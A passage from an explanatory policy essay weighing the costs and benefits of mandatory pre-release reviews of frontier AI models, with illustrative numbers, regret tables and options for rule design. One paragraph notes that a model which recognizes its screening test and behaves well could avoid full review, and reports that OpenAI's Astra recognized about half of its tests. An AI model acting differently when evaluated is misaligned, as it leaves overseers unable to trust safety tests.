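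If the developer would have spent 60 of the 90 days on its own tests, the rule adds only 30 days. That delay results in 82 deaths, and the break-even share falls to about 8%. But e then covers only the harm that the developer's own tests would have missed.

The formula applies when the review delays only one model. If the review also delays every later model, B has to include their benefits too. If one of those models is a superintelligence that could stop most deaths, the calculation becomes much like Bostrom's timing rule.

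### Where the numbers would come from

Surveys give some idea of q. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* describes a June 2026 study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 272 experts. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more if current practice continues. The researchers counted more than a million deaths, among other outcomes, as a catastrophe.

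If developers release 100 frontier models in those five years, a 10% chance is about 1 in 1,000 for each model. Someone who thinks the true chance is 1% gets 1 in 10,000. Informed people might hold either estimate, and the difference is enough to move a review in the table from easy to justify to unable to break even. The survey also covers slow social harms that no test before release would catch. Dividing the risk equally is crude too, because some models are far more dangerous than others.

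There is even less evidence about e, the share of harm a review would remove. One way to estimate it is to split it into steps. If reviewers find half of the dangerous faults and get half of those fixed, they remove 25% of the harm, which is just enough to break even in the second row of the table. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that in early 2025 a panel of 24 American experts considered 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were not optimistic about the feasibility or desirability of most of them, and became more skeptical over three rounds of questions. Their skepticism is a reason not to assume a high e, although the panel was small and answered before any of the state laws on frontier AI had passed.

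Tools that score AI bills can't determine whether a rule would do more good than harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows how strongly a bill emphasizes goals such as safety, national security and competition, but states that the tool does not judge whether the bill would work. The paper also warns that commercial chatbots, which some policymakers already use to score legislation, give different answers depending on the prompt and the model.

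The closest evidence for B is Hua's study of programmers, who got about as much done without Fable 5. It suggests that a short delay to one model does little harm when a good substitute exists, but it measured merged code rather than lives. A thousand lives a year is therefore a high estimate for most new models, and probably makes the review look worse than it would be.

### RAND's question: what must be true?

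*Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, an October 2025 RAND report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, applied the same reasoning to AI risks in general. Jackson and Frelinger ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. An analyst starts with the cost of a measure and works out how many incidents of a given size it would have to prevent. People therefore don't need to agree first on how likely a disaster is.

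Jackson and Frelinger built their scenarios by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The damage ranges from millions of dollars to billions or more. A later paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), cites the faulty 2024 CrowdStrike update, which cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion.

Suppose an oversight program costs $1.3 billion a year, a made-up figure. The table shows what the program would have to achieve to justify that cost if it had no other benefits.

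| Cost of one incident | Incidents the program must prevent |
|---|---|
| $13 million | 100 a year |
| $1.3 billion | One a year |
| $13 billion (a CrowdStrike-sized failure) | One every ten years |
| $10 trillion (a million deaths at $10 million each) | One every 7,700 years |

The bottom row, which uses the official American value of preventing a death, shows the method's strength and weakness. Almost any program looks worthwhile if it might prevent a large enough disaster, but if such a disaster happens only once in thousands of years, nobody could tell from the record whether the program had prevented one. A program aimed at smaller incidents has to prevent far more of them to be worthwhile, but officials can check within a few years whether it is doing so. A legislature should therefore ask which row a rule's supporters are relying on.

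Jackson argues that smaller failures deserve more attention. He expects frequent "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems. No single one would be a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel much of AI's benefit. Jackson compares four hypothetical futures with the same large benefit from AI but different amounts of harm from accidents, and he measures success by the benefit minus the harm. He doesn't consider who benefits and who is harmed, so a future that looks good on average could still be bad for many people.

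His argument is also relevant to displacement. He thinks a country that reaches advanced AI second can still come out ahead if it manages accidents better than the leader. But accidents caused by the leader's models may also hurt the waiting country while it has none of the benefits. An analyst should count those losses in K.

Jackson mostly recommends resilience, which means preparing people, companies and infrastructure to withstand AI accidents and recover from them. In the formula, resilience lowers H rather than q. If better preparation cut the deaths from a disaster by 30%, it would do more good than a review that removed 25% of the expected harm, without delaying the model. It would cost money, and it would do little against a disaster that people can't recover from. A fair assessment still compares the review with both resilience measures and doing nothing.

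### Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

A legislature may have to vote even though its advisers cannot agree on q. Suppose it can choose between no review, a 30-day review that removes 40% of the expected harm, and the 90-day review, which removes 60%. The 30-day review takes a third as long but removes two-thirds as much harm, because reviewers find the most obvious faults first. The table gives the expected deaths per model from both the disaster and the delay, again with invented numbers and K at zero.

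| Option | If q is 1 in 10,000 | If q is 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 1,000 | 353 |
| 30-day review | 142 | 682 | 42 |
| 90-day review | 287 | 647 | 187 |

**Expected value** weights each column by its probability and favors the option with the fewest deaths on average. With these numbers, no review is best if the chance that q is 1 in 1,000 is below about 12%, the 30-day review is best if it is between about 12% and 80%, and the 90-day review is best if it is above about 80%. Advisers who disagree sharply about that chance might still agree on the 30-day review.

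When experts disagree, this rule gives a lot of influence to the more worried ones. If half of them say 1 in 1,000 and half say 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 1,800, much closer to the first figure. An average can also hide how often a policy is pointless. Charles Jones ran 10 million simulations to test his estimate of how much spending on AI risk is worthwhile, varying the size of the risk and the effect of the spending. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount was slightly more than 8% of national output. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not have worked.

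Minimax regret is a decision rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret is the number of additional deaths compared with the best option in the same column, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Having no review has a largest regret of 353, because it leads to 1,000 deaths where the 90-day review would have led to 647. The 30-day review never leads to more than 42 additional deaths compared with the best option, so it is the choice under this rule.

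The rule's choice depends on which scenarios are on the list. If someone adds a scenario in which q is 1 in 100, the 30-day review leads to 6,082 expected deaths and the 90-day review to 4,247. The shorter review now has a regret of 1,835, and the rule switches to the longer one, however unlikely the new scenario is. Anyone who can add an extreme scenario can therefore decide the outcome. People who fear overregulation could do the same by adding a scenario in which AI has a huge benefit.

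Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed, uses a computer to run a policy through hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Analysts look for options that do acceptably well in most of them, identify the conditions under which each option fails, and then try to improve it. RAND's study of driverless cars worked in much this way, with 500 scenarios. In the example here, the failures depend on q alone:

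- Below about 1 in 4,900, no review is best.
- Between about 1 in 4,900 and 1 in 1,200, the 30-day review is best.
- Above about 1 in 1,200, the 90-day review is best.

Advisers then only have to agree on which of the three ranges is right, which is easier than agreeing on a number. The method takes more work than the others, and somebody still has to decide what counts as "acceptably well". It also can't test for a harm nobody has thought of.

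Some policy groups use a simpler version of the same idea. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes five tests for near-term rules on AI systems that do AI research. A rule should focus on serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have some benefit even if the feared technology never arrives. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create an agency that officials are likely to misuse. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which sets out the same tests, says its authors aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides.

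A compulsory 90-day review would do badly on the third test, since it delays every model even if none is dangerous. A duty to report incidents would do better, because reports are useful whether or not models are dangerous, and they don't delay releases. However, a rule that everyone would accept in every scenario may do too little in the worst one. IFP's tests are a good guide to what a legislature should do first, but they shouldn't rule out stronger measures if the evidence of danger grows.

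### When the harm can't be undone

The review in the last row of the first table can't break even as calculated there. But if a legislature counts a disaster that people can't recover from ten times as heavily, for the sake of future generations, the review needs to remove only 25% of the risk to break even.

The same weight must apply to irreversible harm that the review causes. In the row where K is 500, if all of K is a higher chance of the same disaster at a less careful developer, the tenfold weight lowers the break-even share from 75% to 52%, and no weight could bring it below 50%. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reply to objections about delay but a much weaker one to concerns about displacement. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview with the defense expert Jim Mitre, makes a similar point about a moratorium that lets China race ahead.

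Waiting also has value when a mistake would be permanent, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but only if people learn or repair something in the meantime. A 90-day review in which reviewers learn nothing and fix nothing only postpones the danger. The same argument applies to the rule itself, since a pause that becomes permanent is harder to correct than a review that a legislature can repeal next year. A delay can also do irreversible harm to individuals, such as patients who die during it, even though society as a whole can recover from their loss.

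If each model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one across 100 models is 9.5%. Congress corrected its drug rules after disasters, but lawmakers can't count on being able to correct an AI rule after such a disaster.

One extreme response is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This would justify almost any restriction, since someone can imagine a disaster from nearly every technology, and it gives no guidance when both the AI and the restriction could end in disaster. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is more practical. It recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible, without restricting the pace of AI. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*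 (RAND, 2026) likewise recommends resilience, because experts disagree so much about the speed and risks of the technology. Neither strategy depends on one forecast, but both would help less if a single model could cause a disaster that nobody could withstand.

### Designing a rule to do less harm

Legislators can change most of the terms in the formula by changing the rule, but each change has a drawback. The examples below use the same invented numbers to show how serious the drawback must be before it outweighs the gain. They assume the 90-day review that removes 60% of the risk, with q at 1 in 1,000 unless stated otherwise.

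**Deadlines** limit T. Without one, a 90-day review might take 180 days and lead to 493 deaths instead of 247. But disputed evidence on drugs approved just before an FDA deadline suggests that reviewers in a hurry miss things. Cutting the review from 90 to 45 days saves about 123 lives, so it is worthwhile only if the shorter review still removes at least 48% of the risk, compared with 60% for the full review. The law also has to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval encourages developers to submit late or confusing evidence, while automatic refusal removes most of the pressure on officials to decide.

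**Triggers tied to evidence** limit the long review to models that show signs of danger. Suppose every model takes a 10-day screening test, which flags one in five for another 80 days of review. The average delay is 26 days, which leads to 71 deaths. If the test flags 80% of the danger and the full review removes 60% of that, the policy leads to 591 expected deaths, compared with 647 for a 90-day review of every model. With q at 1 in 10,000, it leads to 123 deaths instead of 287. This option leads to fewer deaths than either fixed review in both scenarios, which is the kind of improvement that robust decision-making is meant to find.

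When q is 1 in 1,000, fully reviewing every model is better than reviewing only flagged models if the screening test catches less than about 71% of the danger. A model that recognizes the test and behaves well would avoid the full review, and OpenAI's Astra recognized about half of its tests. Developers could also train a model to stay just below the threshold. Fully reviewing a random sample of unflagged models would show how often the test fails, but it would delay models that are probably safe.

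A trigger is also useless if nobody can act on it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain a model.

**Exemptions for defensive or medical use** lower B by letting some people use the model during the review. If exempt users account for 40% of the benefit, the delay leads to 148 deaths instead of 247, and the break-even share falls from 25% to 15%. The government did something similar when it restored access to Mythos 5 for some organizations first.

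A medical exemption carries risks because people can use a general-purpose model for more than its approved purpose. A model that helps a hospital design a drug may also help someone design a toxin. Thieves also have more places to steal the model from, and companies will describe ordinary products as medical. The exemption in this example saves 99 lives, so it does net good if it brings back less than about 10% of the original risk. Officials could limit the risk by approving named users who work on the developer's own secure servers, but small clinics and foreign researchers would struggle to qualify.

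**Expiry dates** limit how long a mistaken rule can last. If q is 1 in 10,000, the 90-day review causes 187 more deaths than it prevents for every model, and an expiry date ends the review even if nobody admits it was a mistake. But if q is 1 in 1,000, each model released after the rule lapses misses a review that would have saved 353 lives. An expiry date therefore helps only if lawmakers examine the evidence before deciding whether to renew the rule. They may be too busy or divided to do so, and a developer may hold back its riskiest model until the rule ends.

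Another reason to reassess a rule regularly is that it can become less effective over time. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* argues that controls on dangerous AI capabilities work for only a limited time and can weaken even if nobody changes the policy. As models become cheaper to build, a review of the leading developers would cover less of the danger but cause the same delay. RAND recommends using the time these controls provide to build defenses against specific harms, such as controls on the other materials someone would need to turn an AI model's advice into a weapon. An expiry date gives officials a reason to check whether those defenses have been built.

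**Planned evaluation** can replace invented numbers with measured ones, though it doesn't change any term immediately. Reviewers could record the day they found each serious fault. If they found nearly all the faults within the first 30 days of each of 20 reviews, the legislature could shorten the review with little loss of safety. To measure what reviewers miss, officials could plant faults in some models and count how many the reviewers find. CNAS (2025), a Washington national security research group, recommends a formal process for reviewing AI incidents and learning from them. These incident reviews could show whether a fault was visible before release.

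Evaluation takes time from the same scarce specialists who do the reviews. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and an agency that wants to keep its budget has a reason to count trivial faults as serious. Evaluation also cannot reveal q for a disaster that happens once in a thousand models. But it can improve the estimates of e, T and parts of K, so that lawmakers who still disagree about the danger know how large it would have to be to justify the rule.
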